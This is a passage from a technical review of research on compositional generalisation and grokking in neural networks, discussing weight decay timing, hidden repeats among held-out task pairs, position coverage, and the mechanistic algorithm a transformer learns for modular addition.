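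In an addition task with numbers from 0 to 999, the experimenters left out every sum in which both numbers lay between 400 and 600, so that a network could not copy the answer to a nearby sum. Small starting weights or large weight decay generally gave good results on the missing block, while the opposite settings did not generalise perfectly. The task is always addition, so the result concerns new inputs rather than a new pair of tasks.

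A test on step-by-step logical arguments gave more indirect evidence that the solution changed. With large starting weights, training became slower as the dataset grew, then faster as it grew further. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the network memorized the examples until there were too many, then switched to a general rule. Models with smaller starting weights also predicted computer code and encyclopaedia text better after training on 40 billion tokens. But predicting ordinary text draws on many abilities, so this improvement is weak evidence about how well the models combine operations.

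### When weight decay acts

These experiments kept weight decay constant throughout training, whereas Ali (2026), in *Critical Windows of Complexity Control*, varied when it was switched on. The task uses eight operations, each a random rearrangement of sixteen symbols. Training included 45 of the 64 ordered pairs, each with all sixteen symbols, and left out the other 19.

Random rearrangements remove several of the shortcuts available in the arithmetic grid. They have no totals to add, and applying two of them in the opposite order usually gives a different result. An untrained pair is also extremely unlikely to have the same effect as a trained one. The two-layer transformers received only final answers, so high accuracy on the 19 pairs is strong evidence that they combined what they had learned about the separate operations.

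Without weight decay, accuracy on the untrained pairs was 15 per cent. Ali describes this as chance, although a uniform guess among sixteen symbols would be right about 6 per cent of the time. Constant weight decay raised accuracy to 91 per cent. Applying weight decay only between steps 5,000 and 10,000 of a 20,000-step run worked equally well, giving 93 per cent.

Ali then kept total weight decay (strength multiplied by number of steps) constant and changed only when it was applied. The table shows accuracy on the untrained pairs, averaged over three runs.

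| Timing | 2,000 steps, strong | 5,000 steps, weaker |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 10% | 15% |
| Middle | 85% | 91% |
| Late | 50% | 74% |

The early boundary was sharp. A 5,000-step window gave 15 per cent when it began at step 0, 61 per cent (with large differences between runs) when it began at step 100, and 93 per cent when it began at step 400.

Ali concludes that weight decay has no effect in the earliest part of training. But the windows that began at steps 0 and 400 share 4,600 of their 5,000 steps, so they should have had similar results if weight decay in the first 400 steps did nothing. More likely, strong weight decay at the start does lasting harm to the network. Weight decay over the whole run also began at step 0 and worked, but it was only a quarter as strong.

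The study's mathematical account does not settle this. It assumes that a network learns a separate table for each pair at a fixed rate and a shared solution at a rate proportional to the square of the starting weights. Under these assumptions, weight decay would help if it were applied after the tables formed but before the shared solution did. The theorem about ineffective early weight decay covers only windows that end before this period begins, which Ali estimates at 200 to 500 steps, but the early windows in the experiment lasted at least 2,000 steps. The model's shared solution also cannot produce the different symbols that different pairs require, because for a given starting symbol it can only multiply one fixed vector by a number that depends on the pair. The experimental results do not depend on this theory, but they still lack a good explanation.

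These results also complicate the advice to use small starting weights. Ali multiplies a common default size by a scale factor, so here a larger number means larger weights. With a well-placed window, all twelve runs at a scale of 1.1 exceeded 50 per cent on the untrained pairs, with a mean of 97 per cent. At 0.5, only eight of twelve did, and the mean was 64 per cent. Zhang and colleagues' two-layer network failed to compose at γ = 0.5, which corresponds to a scale of 1.0. A difference between the tasks could explain some of this, because a network that ignores order can fit all the training data in the arithmetic grid but not in the task with random rearrangements.

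Across forty runs with different amounts of weight decay, Ali measured how many directions the weights used after a fifth of the training. Networks with moderate condensation did best on the untrained pairs, while those with very spread-out or very concentrated weights failed on them.

The effect of timing survived some changes and not others:

- With four layers, the middle windows averaged about 50 per cent. Of nine such runs, four reached at least 65 per cent and two stayed below 20.
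- With a simpler training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent with momentum, a middle window gave 99 per cent and constant weight decay 52 per cent.
- In a modular addition task that shows grokking, constant weight decay led to high accuracy on held-out cases after about 700 steps, against about 3,500 with a window.
- On a version of SCAN built around the command "jump", no schedule produced a single fully correct test sequence, although 49 to 57 per cent of the individual tokens were right.

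Ali suggests that timing matters only where training can reach both a memorised solution and a compositional one. Most of the comparisons rest on three runs, and the averages are not very stable. Constant weight decay with the same settings gave 91 per cent in one experiment and 77 per cent in another.

### Learning from sequences of two actions

The training objective can matter as much as these settings. *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (Detkov and Thomson, 2026) studies world models, which are networks that predict how an action changes the state of an environment. Its artificial worlds have about a thousand states, and each action takes every state to some next state. The actions obey a rule that the model is never told, such as "right" always undoing "left".

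Training left out 5 per cent of the transitions (one action taken in one state) rather than pairs of actions. The model can infer a missing transition only from a relation between actions. If "left" leads from state 1 to state 2, then "right" must lead from state 2 back to state 1. The states have no meaningful order, so the model cannot get the answer by noticing that 1 and 2 are neighbours.

Detkov and Thomson compared two ways of training a model on the same two-action sequences. In one, the model received the state after the first action before predicting the state after the second. In the other, the input omitted this intermediate state, so the model had to predict the result of both actions from the starting state alone. In both cases, the model also learned to predict the intermediate state.

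With the intermediate state visible, the models learned every training transition but stayed at chance on the missing ones. This held for transformers, recurrent networks and a third type, state-space models. In a world where one action undoes another, a transformer with 17 times as many parameters did no better. With the intermediate state hidden, accuracy on the missing transitions averaged 96 per cent for three kinds of rule:

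- One action undoes another.
- Two actions lead to the same place in either order.
- One action has the same effect as two others in turn.

In the parity experiments, by contrast, intermediate results helped. The difficulty there was learning the task at all, and the models could also write out the intermediate results during the test. In the artificial worlds, single transitions are easy to memorize, so a model that sees the intermediate state can treat each transition as an isolated fact. Hiding that state forces the model to represent how actions combine.

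The method failed on periodic actions, which return to the starting state after three, four or five repetitions. Accuracy stayed below 1 per cent even when training sequences of up to eight actions contained the full cycle. The number of facts needed doesn't explain this, because inferring a transition in a cycle of three takes two known transitions, while inferring one from the fact that two actions give the same result in either order takes three. Detkov and Thomson do not identify the cause. In all types of world combined, many wrong answers were the result of a different action in the same state. These made up 64 per cent of errors when intermediate states were visible and 36 per cent when they were hidden.

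The models also had difficulty with longer chains of inference. Some missing transitions follow directly from the training data, while others follow only after the model has worked out another missing one. In worlds where two actions can swap places, models trained on two-action sequences got 95 per cent of the direct cases right, 49 per cent of those that needed one further inference and 15 per cent of those that needed two. Training on four-action sequences raised accuracy on the cases that needed one further inference to 95 per cent. The models almost never got a case right before they had learned the cases it depended on, which suggests that they used earlier answers to work out later ones.

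The two kinds of training also produced different results in less artificial settings. In a simulated house, models predicted what an agent would see after moving. Hiding the intermediate view raised accuracy from 50 to 83 per cent when one movement undid another, and from 51 to 93 per cent when the order of two movements made no difference. Detkov and Thomson also fine-tuned language models on family relations and similar facts with invented names. Models trained on sentences such as "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which leave out the person in between, were 73 per cent accurate on missing grandparents, compared with about 1 per cent for models trained on sentences that named that person. Neither wording taught the models to infer a child from a parent. In an artificial family tree, this inference worked almost perfectly when every parent had one child, but accuracy fell to 63 per cent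 when one parent in ten had a second.

The grandparent result has a weakness that also affects tests on untrained pairs. Training leaves out "Dana's grandparent is Vera" but includes "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", which gives the same answer in other words. Detkov and Thomson measured this effect in an artificial world where action C has the same effect as A then B. When they removed every training sequence in which A then B revealed a missing result of C, accuracy on the missing transitions fell from 92 to 50 per cent.

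## Experiments on the choice of held-out pairs: hidden repeats and uneven coverage

A test on task pairs can have the same flaw as the grandparent test, because two pairs with different names can compute the same function. In the arithmetic grid, +5 then +1 and +1 then +5 both add 6, so if training covers one, a correct answer on the other is not evidence that the model has reusable operations. The grid's sixteen cells compute only ten distinct functions.

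| Total change | Pairs that produce it |
|---|---|
| +10 | +5 then +5 |
| +6 | +5 and +1, in either order |
| +3 | +5 and −2, in either order |
| +2 | +1 then +1 |
| −1 | +1 and −2, in either order |
| −3 | +5 and −8, in either order |
| −4 | −2 then −2 |
| −7 | +1 and −8, in either order |
| −10 | −2 and −8, in either order |
| −16 | −8 then −8 |

The grid's two empty cells are both functionally new because they make up the whole −10 row. A random choice of two cells rarely works as well, since only 12 of the 120 possible choices make both missing pairs functionally new. In six of those 12, the missing pairs are the two orders of one combination, and in the other six, each missing pair uses the same operation twice.

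### Random tables and string functions

Two different sequences of operations can give the same output for the same input, an overlap that Pruthi and colleagues call composition equivalence. To measure its effect, they built one set of functions without such overlaps and another with many.

In the first set, each of six functions replaces every letter of a string with another, according to a random one-to-one table. A comparison of all the sequences on 1,000 random strings found no two that computed the same function. The second set has six ordinary string functions, and different sequences of these often compute the same function. For example, sorting a string doesn't change which letter is most frequent, so "sort, then take the most frequent letter" equals "take the most frequent letter, then sort". Sorting and moving every letter one place along the alphabet also give the same result in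 either order, for any string without a z.

No sequence used a function twice, which left 30 ordered pairs. The models trained on 24 of them and were tested on the other six. Longer sequences, of up to six functions, had the same 80/20 split. An answer counted as correct only if the whole output was right.

With the random tables, direct models scored exactly zero on new sequences of every length from two to six, while step-by-step models were nearly perfect. Direct models did much better with the string functions, especially on sequences of four to six functions. They also became nearly perfect on the random tables when the experimenters added an identity function, which leaves the string unchanged. This function creates exact repeats, since "table A, identity, table B" gives the same result as "table A, table B, identity".

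The networks still had to learn these repeats. In sequences of six tables and one identity, every function has seven versions, one for each position of the identity. Direct models needed about four or five of the seven in training before they could solve the others, so they apparently had to learn from examples that moving the identity does not change the function.

Pruthi and colleagues then varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training, using six-step sequences of string functions. Accuracy was 0.4 per cent when no test sequence had one, 10 per cent when half did, 45 per cent when 70 per cent did, and 78 per cent when all did. Fine-tuned versions of Gemma 3 1B, a language model with a billion parameters, showed the same pattern. An equivalent in training was therefore close to necessary for direct models in this experiment, but it was not enough. Some equivalents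 matched the test sequence on only part of the inputs, and some groups of equivalent sequences had too few members to learn from.

### Near-repeats

Exact repeats are easy to define, but string functions often agree on some inputs and differ on others. Pruthi and colleagues therefore linked two sequences if their outputs matched on more than a set share, or cut-off, of 1,000 random inputs. Sequences joined by a chain of links formed one class, and the strictest split put each class entirely in training or entirely in the test. The table shows direct models' scores at different cut-offs.

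| Outputs must match on more than | Accuracy, no shared classes | Accuracy, all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 4% | 70% |
| 25% | 8% | 73% |
| 50% | 28% | 84% |
| 75% | 68% | 88% |
| 95% | 84% | 91% |

An experimenter who removed only near-identical sequences, using the 95 per cent cut-off, would report 84 per cent accuracy on supposedly new functions. Copying could explain this score, because a held-out sequence may still match a trained one on up to 95 per cent of inputs, so a network that copied the closest trained sequence could score up to 95 per cent. The scores at the 75, 50 and 25 per cent cut-offs are also below the most that copying could achieve. Only the 4 per cent in the top row exceeds that limit, and elsewhere Pruthi and colleagues give 1 per cent for the same condition.

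The strictest cut-off, however, merges the 720 possible six-step sequences into just 14 classes, and some members of a class agree on only about 1 per cent of inputs. The classes also tend to differ in their last steps. Sequences in one class mostly end by joining or merging two strings and then substituting letters, while those in another mostly end by merging and then joining. Holding out a whole class can therefore remove most examples of an ending from training. This may partly explain the near-zero score, but it can't explain the zero on random tables, where the split was random.

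Overlaps can also give a misleading picture of step-by-step models. On the string functions, these models sometimes gave the right final answer after wrong intermediate results. On the random tables, their accuracy on final answers exactly matched their accuracy on the full set of steps.

### An audit of 212 held-out pairs

How common hidden repeats are depends on the operations and on how the experimenter prepares the data. Capone (2026), in *Learning a non-linguistic code for inferred rules from reward*, checked this with thirty operations on small coloured grids, such as rotating the grid, moving its contents to one side or changing one colour to another. One network receives examples of a rule and sends eight invented symbols to a second network, which must apply the rule to a new grid. Training covered 639 ordered pairs of operations and left out 212.

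Only 6 of the 212 pairs turned out to be new. Capone found several kinds of repeat:

- Some operations combine into others. Two quarter turns equal a half turn, for example.
- Changing a colour and moving or turning the grid give the same result in either order.
- A held-out pair can equal a trained sequence of three operations in which one step has no effect.
- The experimenter rotated or reflected each training example and shuffled its colours, a common way to add variety to training data. This turns many trained pairs into held-out ones. "Move everything left, then add a border", turned by 90 degrees, becomes "move everything up, then add a border".

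The six new pairs also occurred as consecutive steps in trained sequences of three, so Capone tested composition on three-step sequences instead. Training left out 300 of these sequences, of which 100 were new. Copying the input would solve none of the 100. The two networks reproduced the whole output grid for 19 per cent of them when the second network's error signal could reach the first, and for 16 per cent when the first learned only from a reward for success.

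Capone compared sequences on 19 specially designed grids and 2,000 random ones, but a match on all of these does not prove that two sequences always agree. The audit looked only for sequences that match on every tested grid (apart from ties), so some of the 100 new sequences may still be near-repeats by Pruthi and colleagues' stricter standard. A second set of operations gave over 200 new three-step sequences out of 300, so the very low count for pairs is not typical of every set.

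There was also little sign of reusable parts in the successes. The message for a pair contained the usual message for one of its operations in only 2 to 4 per cent of cases, compared with about 1 per cent expected by chance. Capone found no evidence that the second network carried out the operations one after another.

Long sequences can contain an even simpler repeat. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) describes a model that seemed to follow chains of 60 relations between entities. When the experimenters replaced individual activations with those from another chain, they found that the answer depended mainly on the last few relations, so chains with the same ending were effectively the same task. The experimenters later rebuilt the data from permutations, which never map two different entities to the same one.

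### Repeats in real programs

In real programs, nobody has a complete list of the component functions, so a full audit is much harder. Pruthi and colleagues tried a partial audit with LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, and Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The model had to predict a program's output. They chose nine problems with six solutions each. Solutions to the same problem compute the same function, though their code may look quite different.

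The researchers fine-tuned the model on three datasets of equal size, which included four of the six solutions to none, five or all nine of the problems. Accuracy on the remaining solutions rose substantially as the data included more problems, but improved very little when it included none. The effect persisted when random strings replaced the function names, so the model wasn't just associating a name with typical outputs.

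The case shows that training on one program can help a model with another that computes the same function. It is weaker evidence about whether the model recombines parts, because two solutions may use different libraries and share few components. Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control coverage, length or structure, and they do not claim that equivalence is the only cause. They assume that the model's original training did not include predicting program outputs, and they support this by pointing to its low accuracy before fine-tuning. The model improved on one function even though the training data contained none of that function's solutions, perhaps because the data included a similar function with another name.

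### Rereading an earlier result

Composition equivalence may also explain unclear scores from earlier experiments. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, trained transformers on chains of five steps. Each step applied one of four random symbol tables or the identity, giving 5⁵ = 3,125 possible chains. Step-by-step models solved nearly all of them after training on only about 100. Direct models failed to generalise to the full set even after training on 2,000, but scored well above zero.

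Pruthi and colleagues, whose own direct models scored zero on random tables, think the likely reason is that Ramesh and colleagues averaged accuracy over trained and untrained chains together and used identity steps that could create repeats. With the averaging alone, a network that solved only its 2,000 trained chains would score 64 per cent. Ramesh and colleagues also gave credit for each correct symbol, so guesses would add a little to the score.

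The identity steps are a less convincing explanation for this experiment. Each position had its own four tables, so shifting the identity never turned one chain into another. In a separate experiment, all five positions used the same four tables, and Ramesh and colleagues note that the 3,125 chains computed only 1,365 different functions.

### Measuring coverage

A functionally new pair can still be an unfair test if training rarely shows its components in the right positions. Instead of only asking whether a component is missing, Pruthi and colleagues measure how far the test differs from training. For sequences of *k* steps, the shift in positions is

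D_pos = (1/*k*) Σ_*j* Σ_*i* *P*_test(*i*, *j*) ln[*P*_test(*i*, *j*) / *P*_train(*i*, *j*)],

where *P*(*i*, *j*) is the share of sequences with component *i* in position *j*. The value is zero if every component is equally common in each position in training and in the test.

In the arithmetic grid, −2 and −8 each come first in three of the fourteen trained pairs and in half of the test pairs. Each contributes ½ ln(½ ÷ 3/14), or about 0.42, which gives a total of about 0.85 for the first position. The second position gives the same total, so D_pos is about 0.85. If −8 never came first in training, D_pos would be infinite, as it would be for the missing second position in the parity experiment. A similar measure compares how often two components are next to each other. It is always infinite for task pairs, because the test pair never occurs in training, so it is useful only for longer sequences.

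Pruthi and colleagues increased D_pos in small steps by making half of the functions more common at each position in training and the other half more common in the test. The accuracy of both direct and step-by-step models fell steadily. It fell faster on the string functions, perhaps because overlaps encourage shortcuts that stop working when positions change. Biased sampling also reduced the number of different training sequences, from 360 to 50 at the extreme, which could have lowered accuracy by itself. To test this, a control used equally few sequences with no shift in positions. On the string functions, accuracy was higher in the control, so the shift itself did some of the damage. On the random tables, removing the shift barely changed the loss, so almost all of it came from having fewer different sequences. Changes in which functions stood next to each other mattered less, and on the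 random tables step-by-step models handled them except in the most extreme cases.

Ramesh and colleagues found a similar dependence on position in step-by-step models. When every training chain kept each function at its own position, the models could not use functions at other positions. Adding 100 chains with functions moved to other positions helped only partly, and no training set produced a model that solved all of the roughly 4 million possible arrangements.

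Ramesh and colleagues suggest that the architecture explains this result for direct models. A transformer's layers run in a fixed order, so a function applied second has to be available in a later layer than the function applied first. A network that handles both orders may therefore need a copy of each function in early and late layers, and training encourages it to form both copies only if each function appears in both positions. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) similarly reports that, without written intermediate steps, transformers could use a fact as the first or second step of a question only if they had trained on it in that position, even though they had learned every fact on its own. According to the review of recent work in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), transformers that use the same weights in several layers can overcome this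 limit, which fits the architectural explanation.

### More tasks, larger networks and more varied tasks

If coverage is good, more data and larger networks can lead to success on new combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, used tasks like those in Schug and colleagues' theory, where each task's network is made by adding several sets of weights together. The learner was an ordinary feed-forward network without modules. Because the tasks are defined so that no two combinations compute the same function, exact repeats cannot explain its success.

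The number of training tasks that the network needed grew more slowly than the total number of tasks. Given enough training data, larger networks also did consistently better on untrained tasks, even though they have more room to memorise. Redhardt and colleagues offer a possible reason by proving that a network can approximate every task with a number of neurons that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, whereas storing each task separately takes exponentially more. As with the earlier theorems, training may not find such a network.

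The benefit depended on which tasks were in training. Accuracy fell when a module was missing or when some modules never occurred together with the rest. It also fell when a few modules were very rare, but not when a few were very common. D_pos has the same asymmetry. A component that makes up a quarter of the test adds about 0.58 to the sum for its position if it makes up a fortieth of training, and lowers the sum by about 0.17 if it makes up half of training.

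These tasks are easier to combine than random tables because the modules are added together and their order doesn't matter. A held-out combination of three modules can also share two of them with a trained combination, so near-repeats are still possible.

Work on in-context learning, where a model infers a task from examples in its input, suggests that the variety of tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on linear functions, each defined by a direction in ten-dimensional space. They used only directions within a certain angle of a fixed direction, and varied that angle between models. When the angle was below about 120 degrees, the models did well on new functions within the trained region and poorly outside it. Above that, they did about equally well in every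 direction. With noisy examples, the change came at about 135 degrees.

The models also seemed to use a different method after the change. The specialised models could beat ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line to data, when they had few examples, because they had learned which functions were likely. After the change, the models performed about as well as least squares. Goddard and colleagues also varied the number of training functions from 4 to 2,048. Models trained on few functions failed even on new ones within the trained region. Some models trained on many similar functions solved new functions within the region but still failed outside it.

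This is evidence that more varied training can replace a specialised solution with a general one, but these functions are not task pairs and have no separate operations to recombine. The trained region was also larger than the angle suggests, because in ten dimensions about 94 per cent of directions lie within 120 degrees of a fixed one. The most distant test functions were still about 60 degrees from any training function.

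### Direct models that solved new functions

Pruthi and colleagues conclude that direct models fail on sequences that compute a new function. At least two results contradict this as a general rule. One comes from Ramesh and colleagues, who paired 25 symbol tables with 25 ways of rearranging the positions in a string. The 625 pairs all compute different functions, but direct models trained on 250 of them could solve all 625. The trained pairs were only 40 per cent of the total, so including them in the average cannot explain this result.

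However, these two operations do not interfere with each other. A table changes which symbols appear, while a rearrangement changes where they appear, so a network can apply either without the result of the other. Ramesh and colleagues suspect that this independence was the deciding factor. The result is evidence that the network has reusable operations, but not that it feeds the output of one into the next.

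Ali's experiment on the timing of weight decay is harder to reconcile with the zero result. Both operations in that experiment rearrange the same set of symbols, so the second depends on what the first did.

| | Pruthi and colleagues | Ali |
|---|---|---|
| Functions | 6 random tables of 26 letters | 8 random rearrangements of 16 symbols |
| Trained pairs | 24 of 30 | 45 of 64 |
| Input | Six letters | One symbol |
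| Correct answer | All six letters right | One symbol right |
| Layers | 3 | 2 |
| Weight decay | One fixed value | Values chosen after a search |
| Accuracy on new pairs | 0% | 91–93% at best |

The amount to learn is similar in the two experiments. A network that stored every trained pair separately would need 24 × 26 = 624 letter replacements in one and 45 × 16 = 720 symbol replacements in the other.

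The difference in scoring can hide partial success, but it can't explain the whole gap. If errors were independent, a network that got each letter right 15 per cent of the time, like Ali's networks without weight decay, would get all six right about once in 90,000 attempts. But a network that got each letter right 91 per cent of the time would get all six right about 57 per cent of the time.

Ali's networks were also trained on more partners for each operation. On average, an operation came first in between five and six trained pairs, compared with four for Pruthi and colleagues. Ali's pairs also included operations followed by themselves. Either difference could help a network separate an operation from its partners, though neither study tested this. Depth may matter too, as Ali's four-layer networks did much worse than the two-layer ones, although Pruthi and colleagues got similar results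 with twelve layers and with three.

Training settings seem the most likely explanation. Ali first tried 36 combinations of starting weights and weight decay, and only a narrow range of weight decay worked. Except with the smaller starting weights, accuracy on new pairs was as low at three times the best value as it was with no weight decay. Pruthi and colleagues used a single common setting for weight decay. Their value can't be compared directly with Ali's, because the training algorithm multiplies weight decay by the learning rate. Going by the published update rules, the total weight decay over Pruthi and colleagues' run was roughly five times the total over Ali's successful run with constant weight decay. Their setting may therefore have been outside the range that works, although that range probably depends on the network and the data.

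Training models on the random tables under a similar range of settings would test this. Until then, the zero result is good evidence that direct models trained in the usual way do not combine random tables, but not that they cannot.

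## Experiments that follow training over time: from memorised to general solutions

A network's solution can change during training even when the training data stay the same. Most of the experiments above tested networks only once, at the end of training, so they could not show such changes. Researchers who tested the same network repeatedly have found that it can memorise every training example first and move to a general solution much later.

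### Grokking in tables of a single operation

Power, Burda and colleagues gave this late change its name in *Grokking* (2022). They trained small transformers on tables of a single operation, such as division modulo 97. In arithmetic modulo 97, counting goes from 96 back to 0, as a clock goes from 12 to 1. Each transformer received the numbers as arbitrary symbols, so it could not use their digits or size.

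One network trained on half of the table answered nearly all the training cells correctly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose for the first 100,000 steps and came close to perfect only after almost a million.

The delay was longer with less training data. On a table that combined rearrangements of five items, with 25 to 30 per cent of the cells in training, removing 1 per cent of the data made the typical delay 40 to 50 per cent longer. With much more data, accuracy on training and held-out cells tended to rise together. Networks trained with weight decay needed less than half as much data to generalise as those trained with most other changes. But some operations never produced grokking. For *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks only memorised, even with 95 per cent of the table in training.

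The held-out cases in these tables are pairs of numbers, and every cell uses the same operation, so grokking here means success on new inputs to a trained task, not on an untrained task pair. Each pair of numbers has only one correct output, so learning a rule for each pair is the same as storing an answer for each example, and there is no separate pairwise solution to rule out. Some held-out sums also appear in training with the numbers swapped, because *a* + *b* equals *b* + *a*. If training covers a random 30 per cent of an addition table, about 30 per cent of the held-out cells will have their mirror image in training.

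Like task pairs, the tables require reusable parts. To fill a held-out cell, the network needs a representation of each number that works with numbers it was never paired with in training. The tables are also simple enough for researchers to work out the network's whole solution.

### The algorithm for modular addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) followed a one-layer transformer as it learned to add two numbers modulo 113. There are 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and the network was trained on 30 per cent of them. It fitted these quickly but took about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) to solve nearly all the others.

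The network performs addition as rotation around a circle. It represents a number *a* by the angle *wa*, where *w* = 2π*k*/113 and the frequency *k* is the whole number of times the numbers 0 to 112 go round the circle. The calculation has three steps.

1. The first weights convert the two input symbols into cos(*wa*), sin(*wa*), cos(*wb*) and sin(*wb*).
2. The attention layer and the small network after it combine these into the cosine and sine of the total angle, using the identities

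   cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

   sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*).
3. For each possible answer *c*, the output weights compute the score

   cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*),

   which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is the correct answer.

For example, when *k* = 14, each unit is a turn of about 44.6 degrees. The number 100 is at 140.2 degrees and 20 is at 172.0 degrees, so their angles add up to 312.2 degrees. This is also the position of 7, which is the correct answer because 120 is 7 more than 113.

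A single frequency would not separate the answers well, because the nearest wrong answer on the circle scores 0.998. The network adds the scores from five frequencies, with *k* = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. An answer that is close to the right one at one frequency is usually far from it at the others, so only the correct answer scores highly overall.

Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation with interventions. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores increased the loss considerably, while keeping only those five lowered it by 70 per cent. Of the network's 512 neurons, 433 closely followed a simple formula with a single frequency. When they replaced these neurons' activations with the values from the formula, the loss rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy did not change. These interventions are much stronger evidence than a regular pattern in the activations alone, because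 they show that the network uses the pattern to produce its answers.

The result is a general implementation of addition, in which the model uses the same representation of a number whichever number it is added to. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports similar periodic features in a model that grokked modular addition with images of the numbers. Correct answers alone would not show that a model uses this algorithm. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) notes that networks without attention can learn algorithms that don't rely on these identities.

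### What changed before accuracy did

Once they knew the five frequencies, Nanda and colleagues used two measures to track how far the algorithm had developed at earlier stages of the same training run. Restricted loss is the network's loss computed from only the parts of its output scores that the algorithm uses. It falls as the general circuit improves. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs after removing only the five frequencies from the scores. It rises when the network stops relying on memorised answers for those pairs.

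| Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Excluded loss | Restricted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Low and flat | High and flat | Rises | Starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Low | Drops suddenly | Levels off | Keeps falling |

The network memorised the training pairs in the first period. In the second, it built the general circuit and gradually came to use that circuit even for pairs it had already memorised. Neither the training loss nor the held-out loss showed this. The network solved new pairs only in the third period, when weight decay removed the memorised solution.

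*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) attributes the delay to noise from the memorised solution, which interferes with the general solution until the general one is strong enough to compete. A network can therefore fail on new cases even though it already contains most of a circuit that could solve them. This is another reason why failure partway through training does not rule out reusable parts.

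Researchers can calculate these measures only after they have worked out the finished network's algorithm, and Nanda and colleagues could not use them to predict when accuracy would rise.

### Why weight decay favours the general circuit

Training can replace a network's solution even after the network answers every training example correctly. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, attribute this to the size of the weights that each circuit needs. The network can still lower its loss on these examples by giving the correct answers higher scores, which makes its predictions more confident. Higher scores usually require larger weights, which weight decay penalises. Training therefore shifts towards the circuit that produces a given score with smaller weights, which Varma and colleagues call the more efficient one.

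On this account, grokking occurs if the general circuit is more efficient than the memorised one but takes longer to learn. The network memorises first because that is quicker. As the general circuit forms, the network can get the same scores more efficiently by strengthening that circuit and weakening the memorised one.

Efficiency also depends on the amount of training data. A memorising circuit needs larger weights for every example it adds, while a general circuit already handles new examples. The two should therefore be equally efficient at some critical number of training examples, and the memorising circuit should be more efficient below it. Varma and colleagues derived several predictions from this and tested them on addition modulo 113.

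One experiment compared how large the weights must be in memorising and general networks. The memorising networks were trained on random answers, which a network can only memorise, and the general ones on so much data that nearly all of their output came from the trigonometric circuit. As the amount of training data increased, the memorising networks needed larger weights to produce the same score, but the general ones did not.

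The theory also predicts, more surprisingly, that a network will lose its general solution if it continues training on too little data. Varma and colleagues tested this by training networks on the full table and then on a small part of it. When that part was small enough, accuracy on the remaining cells fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. As predicted, the change was sharp and came at the same amount of data whatever the strength of weight decay. They call this ungrokking and also found it on other tasks. The smaller training set contained only examples the network had already trained on, all consistent with the general solution. A network that solves untrained cases may therefore stop doing so after further training on a narrow selection of cases it already handles.

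Near the critical amount of data, the two circuits might also coexist at similar strengths. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on 1,500 to 2,050 examples, about 12 to 16 per cent of the table. In at least six, accuracy rose late and ended at only a moderate level, such as 83 per cent. The theory allows this result but does not require it, so the result supports the theory less strongly than ungrokking does.

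The main problem for the account is that grokking can also happen without weight decay, as it did in Power and colleagues' million-step example. Varma and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself tends to produce efficient circuits, adding to the effect of weight decay, but they did not test this. Their theory also assumes that no solutions exist between the memorised and general ones. For task pairs, a pairwise solution is such an intermediate, and a network might stop there if that solution is efficient enough.

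### Small models can skip the memorised stage

The order in which a network finds the two solutions also depends on its size. Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, trained two-layer transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division. Models well above the size needed to memorise their training data still solved held-out cells without any delay, so grokking does not begin as soon as a model is large enough to memorise. For division modulo 113, Song and Ye's estimate that each parameter (a weight or other trained number) can store 0.785 bits puts that size at about 55,000 parameters.

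Song and Ye propose that whether a model first memorises or generalises depends on which it can do faster. They measured how long each model took to solve the held-out cells, and how long a model of the same size took to memorise the same number of random answers. Both times fell as models became larger, but the time to memorise fell faster. Small models found the general solution faster than they could memorise, so they had no separate memorisation stage. Larger models memorised first and then grokked.

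Across ten versions of the task with different primes, the model size at which the two times were equal closely tracked the size at which grokking began in all ten runs, with a rank correlation of 0.988. However, grokking typically began at a size about 32 per cent smaller than predicted, and this gap changed with the training settings. The fitted formulas also predicted that no model size would grok consistently for primes above about 168. Song and Ye found five exceptions between 173 and 191, and none at 193, 197 or 199.

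The evidence comes from small models and a few related tasks, and the tests of depth and starting weights were inconclusive. Still, the results show that models can learn a general solution without grokking, a sudden late rise in accuracy. A researcher who treated grokking as the sign of a general solution would miss the small models that learned one straight away.

### Memorised exceptions that use the general circuit

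In these accounts, memorised and general circuits compete, but they can also share parts. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained a four-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers and gave it wrong answers for 5 per cent of the 40,000 training examples. For example, the answer given for 3012 + 2473 might be 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the correct sum, so the model could fit these examples only by memorising them.

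The model generalised before it memorised, the opposite order from grokking. By step 4,000 it gave correct first digits for nearly all the sums that had wrong answers in the training data, although the data never contained the correct digits for those sums. After step 5,000 it began to give the wrong answers instead. By the end of training it reproduced almost all of them and still added new numbers correctly.

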